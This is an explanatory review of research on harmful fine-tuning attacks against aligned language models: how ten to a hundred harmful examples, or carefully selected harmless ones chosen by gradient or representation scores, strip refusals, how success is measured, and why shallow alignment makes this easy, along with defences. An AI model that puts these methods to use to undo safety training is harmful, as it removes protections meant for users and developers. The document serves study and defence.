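# How few examples shape an aligned model's later learning: the sample efficiency of harmful data and of safety interventions

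## What a training example does to an aligned model

An aligned language model is one that its developer has trained to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, can change that behaviour, sometimes with very little data. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples removed most of its refusals. A harmful example is a training example whose answer complies with a harmful request or is itself harmful. A safety example shows the wanted behaviour, usually a harmful request met with a refusal. The sample efficiency of either kind is how much a given number of examples changes the model's behaviour.

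The first question is how few examples it takes to change an aligned model's behaviour, toward harm or back toward safety. The second is whether training on a few examples early can change what the model learns from many harmful ones later. A small set of safety examples might restore every refusal and still leave the model as easy to corrupt as before, so answering the first question may not answer the second. Most methods that target this later learning are alignment-stage defences, which *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) describes as hardening the model during its original safety training, before any customer or attacker fine-tunes it.

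### The stages of training

Developers build a model in stages, each starting from the weights that the previous stage produced. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns a prompt into an answer. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, which were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports 15.1 to 22 trillion tokens for all but the smallest of its six models.

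Midtraining keeps the same objective but uses a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text, often with more mathematics, code and long documents. Olmo 3 used 100 billion tokens for it, plus 50 or 100 billion more to teach the model to handle long inputs. The larger K2-Horizon models used about 1.9 trillion.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next in most recipes. The model trains on prompts paired with answers and learns to produce the answer given the prompt. The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think, the variant that reasons before it answers, went through 2.27 million such examples twice. Preference training then shows the model a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one. Olmo 3 Think used 200,000 prompts for this stage. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a checking program or another model scores them. Olmo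 3 Think used roughly 100,000 prompts for this. The order varies between recipes. The largest K2-Horizon model went through reinforcement learning first and finished with supervised fine-tuning on 330 billion tokens.

Safety data make up a small part of this training data. Three datasets that Ettinger and colleagues class as safety data supply about 90,000 of the 2.27 million supervised examples (4%) and about 12,000 of the 200,000 preference prompts (6%). Ten harmful examples are far fewer than the safety examples in either stage, but this comparison doesn't measure how much each example changes the weights.

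### From one example to a change in the weights

Take a single prompt with a target answer. The model assigns the answer a probability, one token at a time, and the loss measures how improbable it found the whole:

loss = −log p(answer | prompt; θ)

A token's loss is the negative natural log of the probability the model gave it, so a token given a probability of 1% adds 4.6 to the total loss, while one given 90% adds only 0.1. An aligned model usually gives the opening words of a harmful answer a low probability, so a harmful example starts with a high loss.

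The gradient is a list with one entry for each weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Training moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ(new) = θ − η × (average gradient over the batch)

Each move is called a gradient step, and the learning rate, η, sets its length. The step averages the gradients of a group of examples, called a batch. Larger batches mean fewer updates but less variance, according to *Create a fine-tuning job*, a reference page for Microsoft's fine-tuning service. When all ten examples in a batch teach compliance, their gradients largely agree, so averaging them preserves most of their size. Clean examples in the same batch can dilute the average.

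One pass through the whole dataset is called an epoch. Repeated epochs train the model on the same examples, each time starting from slightly different weights. The push weakens as the model learns. At the output layer, the push to raise a target token's score is proportional to one minus the token's current probability, so it falls from 0.99 to 0.10 as the probability rises from 1% to 90%. In practice the decline is less simple, because the usual optimiser, AdamW, rescales each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. How far a weight moves then depends more on the learning rate than on the raw gradient.

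The learning rate strongly affects how much fine-tuning damages safety. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) split Dolly, an ordinary instruction dataset, into five subsets by their estimated risk to safety and fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B on each at several learning rates. Lower rates consistently did less damage. At 0.00001, the model complied with only 13.9% of harmful test requests even after training on the riskiest subset. Qi and colleagues, using another ordinary dataset, found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more harm. A study that reports only the number of examples therefore omits training settings that can determine the result.

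Many fine-tuning runs leave the original weights unchanged. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a weight matrix W, learns two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product BA to W. A matrix of 4,096 rows and columns holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so the adapter for that matrix holds 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put the usual fraction at under 1% of a model's parameters. According to Hossain and colleagues, this saving makes LoRA and similar adapters the typical choice of companies that fine-tune models for customers. Loss, batches and passes work as they do in full fine-tuning, but a step at the same learning rate moves the model by a different amount, which is another reason to be careful when comparing counts across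 studies.

### Four quantities that studies mix

"Ten examples" can describe very different amounts of training. Four quantities need separate names:

- the number of distinct examples of the kind in question;
- their share of the whole dataset;
- the number of passes over the data;
- the number of gradient steps.

The last of these is the dataset size divided by the batch size, rounded up, then multiplied by the number of passes.

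Suppose someone uploads ten examples to a fine-tuning service and leaves the settings alone. OpenAI's *Data preparation and analysis for chat model fine-tuning* (2023), a guide to its GPT-3.5 Turbo service, estimates the default number of passes with a simple rule. The rule aims for three passes, but if that would show the model fewer than 100 examples, counting repeats, it raises the number of passes to reach 100, up to a limit of 25. Ten examples therefore get ten passes. With a batch size of one, that makes 100 gradient steps. With a batch size of four, each pass takes three steps (the last batch is short) and the run takes 30; with a batch size of ten it takes ten. (The service itself is on the way out: OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* now carries a notice that the platform is closed to new users.)

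The table compares the 100-step case with three other runs. One is Qi and colleagues' ten-example attack on Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. Another is the standard run in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), which examines how harmless data can weaken safety. The last is a single pass over Alpaca, an instruction dataset of about 50,000 examples, at the batch size of 128 that Qi and colleagues used for it.

| Run | Distinct examples | Passes | Batch size | Gradient steps | Examples shown, with repeats |
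|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten harmful examples, Qi and colleagues | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Ten examples, default passes, batch size of one | 10 | 10 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Standard run, *Safety Offset Learning* | 1,000 | 1.2 | 4 | 300 | 1,200 |
| One pass over Alpaca | about 50,000 | 1 | 128 | about 390 | about 50,000 |

Alpaca has about 5,000 times as many examples as the ten-example upload, but one pass over it takes only about four times as many steps. The attack on Llama-2 needed five steps, while pretraining the largest *K2-Horizon* model took 450,000.

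Training a model for more passes over the same examples can make it more harmful. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, none of them openly harmful, and varied only the number of passes. The model fully complied with 7.3% of harmful test requests after three passes, 49.1% after five, and 87.3% after ten. For Llama-2, the same examples produced rates of 54.2%, 72.1% and 68.2%, so going from five passes to ten did not increase compliance. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) notes that studies disagree about the effect of more passes, with one finding slightly less harm and another finding more. It adds that most such experiments are run only once because of their cost, so the size of chance variation is unknown.

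The effect of adding examples also varies. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) used harmless examples from Dolly, selected for their tendency to weaken safety, and found that around 50 to 100 of them did the most harm, while larger selections did less. It suggests that larger selections include more material unrelated to harm, which would mean that the average example did less harm as the count rose.

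Reporting harmful data as a share of the dataset also obscures the number of harmful examples. Hossain and colleagues test defences on datasets in which 5% or 30% of the examples are harmful. Five per cent is about 50 harmful examples in their smallest tasks, which have 1,000 examples each, and about 2,500 in Alpaca. These attacks are equivalent only if behaviour depends on the share of harmful examples rather than the count.

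### How studies measure harm

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which the model shows the behaviour an attacker wanted. In the simplest version, a program searches each answer for stock phrases of refusal, such as "I cannot", and counts every answer without one as a success, so the attack success rate is 100% minus the refusal rate. In other studies, a second language model, the judge, reads the request and the answer and gives a score. Qi and colleagues use GPT-4 as the judge. It rates answers from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and their harmfulness rate is the share that receive a 5.

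Phrase matching can count harmless answers as harmful and harmful answers as refusals. When asked for an article linking vaccines to autism, one of Qi and colleagues' fine-tuned models wrote an article explaining that there is no such link, and phrase matching counted it as harmful. Another answer gave detailed help with a crime but was counted as a refusal because it used the word "illegal" to describe the act. After GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned for one pass over the Alpaca dataset, phrase matching classed 44.6% of its answers as harmful, while the GPT-4 judge classed 31.8% as harmful. OpenAI's moderation tool, which looks mainly for toxic or explicit text, flagged 1.8% of the same answers.

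Judges disagree with one another too. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight evaluators from published work, including phrase matching, safety classifiers and judge models, to the same 1,040 answers from two Llama models under one attack. The attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator's labels gave 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. The cutoff matters as much as the judge. One set of 1-to-5 ratings gave a rate of 4.6% when a 3 counted as success and 1.3% when only a 5 did. Two of the evaluators disagreed about which model was more vulnerable. But all eight gave a far stronger attack a higher success rate than this one, by 58 to 91 percentage points. A change of judge would therefore not erase a jump from 2% to 90% after fine-tuning, but it may erase a three-point gap between two defences.

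A safety judge's reliability depends partly on which answers it has to classify. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares several judges with 6,642 human labels and finds them on average only slightly better than chance. However, those labels cover only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which excludes the obvious refusals. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) had a person label 185 answers that included refusals, and its judge agreed closely with that person. On unsafe English answers, Cohen's kappa was 0.92, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That study also scores refusal and harmful help separately, which is sensible because a model can fail to refuse and still give nothing of use. A safety intervention can also achieve a low attack success rate through over-refusal, in which the model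 turns down harmless requests as well.

Emergent misalignment is the broad harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow bad data such as insecure code. To test for it, studies give the model open questions that don't ask for anything harmful, and a judge rates how far each answer departs from acceptable values. The misalignment score is either the average rating or the share of answers past some cutoff. Rating answers this way is harder for the judge than spotting a refusal, and *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds judges less reliable on subjective criteria.

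Comparisons between studies are even weaker. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that papers seldom define what counts as success, and that a judge with the same overall accuracy on two models can still distort the comparison between them. Hossain and colleagues surveyed 24 recent defences against harmful fine-tuning and found that more than 60% had been tested only on a combination of datasets that no other defence used.

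## How many harmful examples remove refusals

Training 2023 chat models on ten to a hundred harmful examples removed most of their refusals. Later studies found similar weaknesses in newer models, and also found that the number of examples alone predicts little. Some examples do far more damage than others, and some of the most damaging contain nothing harmful.

### The first measurements, in 2023

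Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples, for five passes each time. The examples came from a public collection of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model into harmful answers. They tested the models on 330 other requests covering 11 kinds of use that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. Fine-tuning on ten examples cost under $0.20 and raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of full compliance from 1.8% to 88.8%. Ninety more examples added only three points. Llama-2 needed more data, reaching 50.0% with ten examples and 80.3% with fifty, but using a hundred did not raise the rate further.

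In the same month, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, fine-tuned eight open chat models from five organisations on 100 harmful examples each, in about one hour on a single GPU. They then asked 200 harmful questions on three topics that the training examples had not covered, and checked the answers partly by hand. Before fine-tuning, the share of violating answers ranged from 0% for the two Llama-2 models to 25.5% for Falcon-7B-Instruct. Afterwards, it was at least 98% for all eight. For Llama-2-13B-Chat, the share was 93.0% after training on 50 examples, 99.5% on 100, and 100% on both 500 and 2,000. They report that Meta had used about 100,000 safety examples to align that model.

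| Model | Harmful examples | Passes | Gradient steps | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (Qi and colleagues) | 10 | 5 | not published | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (Qi and colleagues) | 100 | 5 | not published | 1.8% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat (Qi and colleagues) | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat (Qi and colleagues) | 50 | 5 | 25 | 0.3% | 80.3% |
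| Llama-2-7b-Chat (Qi and colleagues) | 100 | 5 | 50 | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat (Yang and colleagues) | 100 | 25 | 25 | 0.0% | 98.5% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat (Yang and colleagues) | 100 | 15 | 15 | 0.0% | 99.5% |

The two sets of percentages are not directly comparable because Qi and colleagues count only answers that their judge gives the top harm score, while Yang and colleagues count any answer that violates the rules. In both studies, though, most of the change had happened by the fiftieth example.

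### Newer and larger models

Later experiments mixed harmful examples into much larger amounts of harmless data. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) did this with 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, from eight families that include Llama 3.1, Qwen 2 and Gemma 2. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 (at most 2%) were harmful and the rest were passages from books. Training ran for five passes over the dataset at a batch size of four, or 6,250 gradient steps. With 25 harmful examples in the dataset, harmful examples made up 125 of the 25,000 examples processed during training, and each was nearly always in a batch with three book passages.

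The outcome was the change in a model's score after fine-tuning, where a judge model scored its answers to 50 harmful requests from 0 to 1. Larger models gained more. After five passes through the data, the gain was 0.063 larger for each unit of the logarithm of the parameter count (standard error 0.020), controlling for model family and the share of harmful data. If the logarithm is natural, a 72-billion-parameter model would gain about 0.24 more than a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same training. Most of that difference appeared early, since the slope was 0.037 after one pass and 0.062 after two. Bowen and colleagues cite earlier evidence that larger models also need fewer examples to learn ordinary material, so the trend may be a result of larger models learning better in general.

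Gemma 2 was the exception. Its larger versions were probably less susceptible than its smaller ones (96% estimated probability), but the smallest version was unusually vulnerable for its size, so that one model may explain the pattern. The overall trend also depends on the kind of harmful data. It held for a political slant, but was weaker and not statistically significant for a triggered backdoor in code. All the open models were trained with the same compressed form of LoRA at a single learning rate, and other settings could give a different slope. Because the regression holds the share of harmful data constant, it doesn't estimate how many harmful examples it takes to stop a model of a given size from refusing.

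Bowen and colleagues sent the same datasets to OpenAI's fine-tuning service. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 learned a moderate amount of harmful behaviour. OpenAI disabled the fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini after its checks found harmful behaviour in both, which suggests that these models had learned it too.

In February 2026 Microsoft reported that training on a single prompt could undo the safety training of 15 open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, although one prompt can be used for many gradient steps.

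Openly harmful data is still effective on more recent small models. *Safety Offset Learning*, from October 2026, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B on a harmful dataset for 300 steps and used a judge to rate the harmfulness of their answers from 1 to 5. The ratings averaged between 4.59 and 4.74 on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, and between 3.24 and 3.97 on two other test sets. These models are therefore still vulnerable, but we can't tell from this result whether they are harder to corrupt than Llama-2, which needed only five steps to reach 50%.

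### Why some examples do more damage than others

Harmless data can weaken refusals too. In the experiments of Qi and colleagues, one pass over Alpaca raised the rate of full compliance with harmful requests from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Dolly raised the rates to 23.9% and 12.1%. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the most weakened. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or that learning to be helpful may conflict with learning to refuse.

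Spread over some 50,000 examples, this is a tiny effect per example. But the average conceals a great deal of variation, and He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What’s in Your “Safe” Data?*, looked for the examples responsible. Their method starts from a standard approximation. Suppose the model takes one plain gradient step on a training example z. The loss on some other example z′ then falls by about

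loss on z′ before − loss on z′ after ≈ η × ⟨g(z), g(z′)⟩

Here η is the learning rate, g(z) is the gradient for example z, and the angle brackets stand for the dot product, which multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the products. A positive dot product means training on either example moves the weights in broadly the same direction. If z is a harmless example and z′ pairs a harmful request with a harmful answer, a large positive value means training on z makes the harmful answer more likely.

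He and colleagues averaged the gradients of ten harmful examples to get g_harm. They then paired the same ten requests with safe answers and averaged those gradients to get g_safe. Each harmless example received the score

score(z) = ⟨g(z), g_harm⟩ − ⟨g(z), g_safe⟩

This equals ⟨g(z), g_harm − g_safe⟩, so anything the harmful and safe answers share, such as the topic of the request, cancels out, leaving the direction that separates answering from refusing. They also scaled all gradients to the same norm, because short answers otherwise dominated the ranking, and used only the first few tokens of each answer, which usually show whether it is a refusal.

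A simpler method compares representations, the lists of numbers a model computes internally as it reads a text. It picks the harmless examples whose representations point in nearly the same direction as those of the harmful ones. The table shows the share of AdvBench requests that Llama-2-7B-Chat answered harmfully after five training passes over 100 examples, averaged over five runs.

| Training data | From Alpaca | From Dolly |
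|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 highest by gradient score | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| 100 lowest by gradient score | 3.8% | 17.5% |
| 100 closest in representation | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| Whole dataset, one pass | 34.6% | 44.8% |

On the same test, 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8%. So 100 well-chosen harmless examples could do as much damage as 100 harmful ones, and more than the whole dataset they came from. He et al. found that the chosen harmless examples were mostly lists, bullet points and mathematics.

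The subtraction in the score was essential. When Alpaca was ranked by similarity to harmful examples alone, the 100 lowest-ranked examples did more damage (53.1%) than the 100 highest (46.6%). Results also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points for the gradient selection from Dolly.

Other work has found damaging examples without using any harmful data for comparison. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* replaces both gradients in the dot product with the example's own:

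self-influence(z) = ⟨g(z), g(z)⟩

This is the squared length of the gradient, and it is large when training on an example would change the model unusually strongly. More than 90% of the highest-scoring examples had very short answers. Training on these made the model less inclined to refuse, but its own answers became too short to be much use. Adjusting the score to also favour longer answers solved this. Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on 100 examples chosen with the adjusted score had an average harm score of 3.47 when the examples came from Alpaca and 3.71 when they came from Dolly, compared with 3.55 for 100 openly harmful examples and about 1.2 for 100 random ones. This selection ignores whether an example resembles harmful data, so the size of the gradient may matter as much as whether it points in a harmful direction.

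Evidence is mixed on whether such selections work on other models. The outliers selected using Llama-2-7B-Chat also weakened Llama 3, Qwen 2, Gemma 2 and Ministral models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, as well as Llama-2 models with 13 and 70 billion. However, *Safety Offset Learning* tested the kind of 100-example Alpaca selection introduced by He and colleagues on its three newer models and found average harm scores of only 1.04 to 1.59 on AdvBench. The ten examples without openly harmful content that had worked well for Qi and colleagues gave scores of 1.00 to 1.26. A cleaned version of the ordinary Alpaca data left the models almost unchanged, at 1.00 to 1.13. The three models may be more robust, or differences in training settings and tests may explain the gap.

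*Safety Offset Learning* proposes another explanation for what makes harmless data dangerous. An aligned model sometimes refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Training the model to answer such a request teaches it to replace a refusal with an answer, as a harmful example does. To test this, the study prepared four versions of the same 100 harmless requests, kept the harmless answers identical, and varied only how often Llama-3.1-8B refused the requests before training, from 6% to 18%, 49% and 88%. After 250 training steps, the average harm scores on AdvBench were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, compared with 1.00 for the original requests. The scores rose with the refusal rate, as predicted, but each version had only one training run.

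Training a model on harmless requests that it initially refuses does not always remove its refusals of harmful ones. In another experiment, the model initially refused two sets of harmless requests at similar rates (91% and 94%), but the attack success rate was 69% after training on one set and 5% after training on the other. In the 5% case, the model could fit the answers by learning to ignore a predictable surface feature of the requests, without becoming less inclined to refuse in general.

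Even with both conditions in place, these examples are less efficient than openly harmful ones. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, the attack success rate rose from 11% when a tenth were of this kind to 94% when all were, and most of the rise came after their share had passed 70%. Even when the rate was 94%, the average harm score was only 2.47, which means that many of the answers counted as successes by phrase matching offered little harmful help.

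The changes in the weights support the theory less strongly than the changes in behaviour do. *Safety Offset Learning* compared the directions of the weight changes after 25 steps of training on 100 examples, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The weight changes from harmless examples that the model initially refused had similarities of 0.14 and 0.30 to those from two openly harmful datasets. Ordinary harmless examples gave almost the same values, 0.11 and 0.29. The gap was larger only in the 5% of weights where the two harmless runs differed most, where the similarities to one of the harmful datasets were 0.13 and 0.04. The weight changes from the two harmful datasets had a similarity of just 0.26 to each other, so datasets can remove refusals without moving the weights in closely matching directions.

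An example's effect also depends on the safety training that came before it. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, aligned their own versions of Llama-2 to control the safety data. For each later fine-tuning task, they selected 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples, choosing either those with representations most similar to the task's data, those with the least similar representations, or a random set. They expected safety training on similar examples to be easier to undo because it would cover only a narrow region, which the new data would then overwrite.

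Harmful examples usually did less damage when the model's safety data were dissimilar to them. In the 13-billion-parameter model with 1,000 safety examples, 100 harmful examples raised the share of unsafe answers to 89.3% when the safety data were similar to them and to 77.7% when they were dissimilar. The 7-billion-parameter model with 5,000 safety examples showed a slight difference in the opposite direction, with 67.0% for similar data and 69.7% for dissimilar. In most of the other comparisons, dissimilar safety data helped by a few points, much less than the difference between a damaging example and a random one.

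The same experiments allow an unusually direct comparison of safety examples and harmful ones, because Hsiung and colleagues knew exactly how many of each the model had seen. Without safety data, the 7-billion-parameter model gave unsafe answers to 63.3% of test requests. Training on 7,774 safety examples lowered this to 3.3%, and then training on 100 harmful examples raised it to 64.0%. With only 1,000 safety examples, the rate after the same harmful training was about 76%, so nearly eight times as much safety data lowered it by only 12 points.

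### What the low counts measure

When Qi and colleagues increased the number of harmful examples for Llama-2 from ten to fifty, the number of gradient steps also rose, from 5 to 25. The jump from 50.0% to 80.3% could therefore come from the wider range of examples, the extra steps, or both.

The Shadow Alignment experiments better separate the effect of more examples from the effect of more training steps. Yang and colleagues used a batch size of 128, so 50 and 100 examples each fit in a single batch and produce one step per pass. If both runs used the same number of passes, the modest rise from 93.0% to 99.5% on Llama-2-13B-Chat came from doubling the examples, not from additional steps.

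Repetition seems to matter most when examples are very few. Qi and colleagues found that the number of passes over the data made little difference with 100 harmful examples, but determined the result for GPT-3.5 Turbo with their ten examples that were not openly harmful. Even counting every repeat, there is much less harmful data than safety data. A hundred examples shown 25 times make 2,500 showings, a fortieth of the roughly 100,000 safety examples used for Llama-2.

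The result also depends on how a study measures harm, even when the training data are the same. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 harmful examples, 80.0% of its answers got their judge's highest score for harm. A study by He and colleagues trained the same model on the same examples and got 65.8%, but it used a larger batch, different test requests and a judge that marked down vague or repetitive answers. Phrase matching on the same answers gave 95.3%. All three figures describe a model that has lost most of its refusals.

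A model that has stopped refusing is of little help to an attacker if it can no longer write a competent answer. Yang and colleagues found almost no loss of ability. On six benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and reading, Llama-2-13B-Chat averaged 55.8 before the attack and 55.1 after it, and the other seven models changed by similarly small amounts or improved. In *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models*, Gong, Ran and colleagues tested three 7-billion-parameter models with different kinds of safety training. They also found that fine-tuning with the right settings could weaken refusals while preserving performance on ordinary tasks.

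In the outlier study, Llama-2-7B-Chat's score on MT-Bench, which rates open-ended answers from 1 to 10, fell from 5.40 to 3.62 after training on 100 harmful examples. But it fell to 3.61 after training on 100 random Alpaca examples, which left the model's refusals intact. The drop therefore appears to come from fine-tuning on so little data at those settings, not from losing refusals. A lower learning rate may explain why Yang and colleagues' models avoided such a drop. They used 0.00001, a fifth of the rate in He and colleagues' set-up, which the outlier study followed.

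The damage can also survive further training. In the same study, much of the harmfulness from the 100 outliers remained after the model was fine-tuned on 2,000 ordinary examples, from either Dolly or a set of clinical questions and answers. It faded faster at high learning rates when the new data were clinical and therefore unlike the first set.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples appears to remove refusals even on topics and in languages absent from the training data, so a high attack success rate probably doesn't mean that the model has merely learned to answer requests like those it was trained on. Yang and colleagues tested only topics that were absent from training. Although their training examples were all in English, the fine-tuned Llama-2-13B-Chat gave violating answers to 98.5% of the questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French, up from about 19% in each. The training examples were also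 single exchanges, yet the model still gave an unsafe answer at the second turn of a conversation in 28 of 30 trials. Gong and colleagues found that harmful data on one topic made models more willing to answer requests on others, though data on a wider range of topics did more damage.

Similarity of style is harder to rule out. Yang and colleagues drew their training and test questions from the same machine-written pool, so the questions probably share a style even though their topics differ. Qi and colleagues used the same system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the user's request) in training and testing. They also used it when measuring the model before fine-tuning, so the prompt alone cannot explain the jump from 1.8% to 88.8%. But a model fine-tuned this way might refuse more often under a different prompt.

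This matters most for their experiment with ten examples that had no openly harmful content, where the test requests also followed the format of the training examples, including a fixed opening phrase. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 87.3% compliance after ten passes therefore applies to requests in that format, and the rate for plainly worded requests could be lower.

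## Why small updates undo safety training

Safety training might be easy to undo because it changes only the first words of an answer, because it depends on a small part of the model, or because pretraining outweighs it. Harmful answers might also be so improbable for an aligned model that learning a few of them has unusually wide effects. These explanations overlap, but they lead to different predictions about how easily refusals can return.

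### Shallow alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call alignment shallow when it changes a model's output mainly over the first few tokens, just enough to start a refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The opening words largely determine what follows, even in a base model, which has had pretraining but no safety training. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. Starting its answers with "I cannot" reduced the rate to 16.4%, and starting them with a longer apology reduced it to 2.1%. The model had already learned in pretraining how refusals usually continue, so safety training could reduce harmful answers by supplying only the opening.

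To see whether it does, the researchers compared aligned and base models one token at a time. They took harmful answers written in advance and, at each position, gave both models the request and the answer so far. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two models' predictions for the next token are:

KL = Σ p_aligned(v) × log [p_aligned(v) / p_base(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and the divergence is zero when the predictions match. For both Llama-2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. So once a harmful answer has started, the aligned model continues it much as the base model would. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful content for 42.1% of the requests when it was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and for 57.0% when it was given the first forty.

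Harmful fine-tuning also changes the first few tokens of a response most. Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and found the highest losses and the largest gradients at these tokens. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

The usual training data help to explain why alignment ends up shallow. People who write safety examples have no reason to write a response that starts with harmful instructions and then refuses, and a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces one during reinforcement learning. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds that once a refusal has begun, the base model already gives the rest of it a high probability, so training on the later tokens changes the model little. If the model gives the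 next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at that position is smaller than C√(2ε), where C is a constant. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also traces the problem to gradients that favour early tokens.

The bound is tight only when ε is close to zero, and real models' predictions are less certain than that. Lyu and colleagues regard probabilities of around 0.5 as high for ordinary text, where many wordings are possible. A token at that level still receives half the maximum gradient at the output layer. Later refusal tokens therefore contribute less to training than early ones, but more than the idealised theorem suggests.

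If the first tokens matter so much, protecting them during fine-tuning should protect refusals. Qi, Panda and colleagues tested this with a modified loss, which multiplies the ordinary gradient at token t by a weight:

w_t = 2 / (1 + r_t^β_t)

Here r_t is the token's current probability divided by its probability under the original aligned model, and β_t sets the strength of the restraint. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token's probability rises above its original value. β is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. A token that has become ten times as probable keeps 48% of its ordinary gradient in the first position, 2% in the next four and 89% anywhere later. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

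| Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers, ordinary loss | Harmful answers, restrained loss | Task score, ordinary loss | Task score, restrained loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |
| Dialogue summaries (Samsum) | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries (SQL Create Context) | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

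This is good evidence that early tokens matter, although the constraint lowered the mathematics score by four points. The constraint helps only a company that controls how customers fine-tune its model, because someone who has downloaded the weights can use the ordinary loss.

Qi, Panda and colleagues also tried to make the alignment deeper. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. Half the time the refusal came after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer instead of at the start, so the model learned to refuse even after it had begun to comply. They mixed in ordinary requests with the model's own original answers to preserve its other behaviour. After this training, starting an answer with five harmful tokens led to harmful content in 2.8% of cases, down from 42.1%. With forty tokens, the rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The divergence from the base model also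 extended much further into the answer than before.

Harmful fine-tuning still broke the more deeply aligned model, and its refusals survived harmless fine-tuning only slightly better than before. This is the main problem with shallow alignment as a full explanation, because adding depth should then have helped more. Lyu and colleagues also doubt that depth is the right measure, because a model can switch to harmful content even after a long refusal.

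Alignment also does not have to be shallow. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a conversation before making a decision about it. The differences from the untrained model are spread across the assessment, peak near the decision and then fade. According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the evidence for shallowness is compatible with refusal being partly modular in some models, but it is not enough to show that post-training changes only style or that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

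### Low-dimensional safety

The token-by-token results describe where in an answer safety training acts. Other researchers have looked for where it acts inside the model, and many have found that refusal depends on a small part of the model.

As a model reads a request, it computes a representation, a long list of numbers, at every layer. A direction is a fixed pattern of changes to those numbers. Arditi and colleagues argued in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that a single direction controls whether a model refuses. If so, fine-tuning only has to weaken one component of the representation to weaken refusals on every topic. That would be consistent with earlier experiments, in which the effect spread to new topics and languages.

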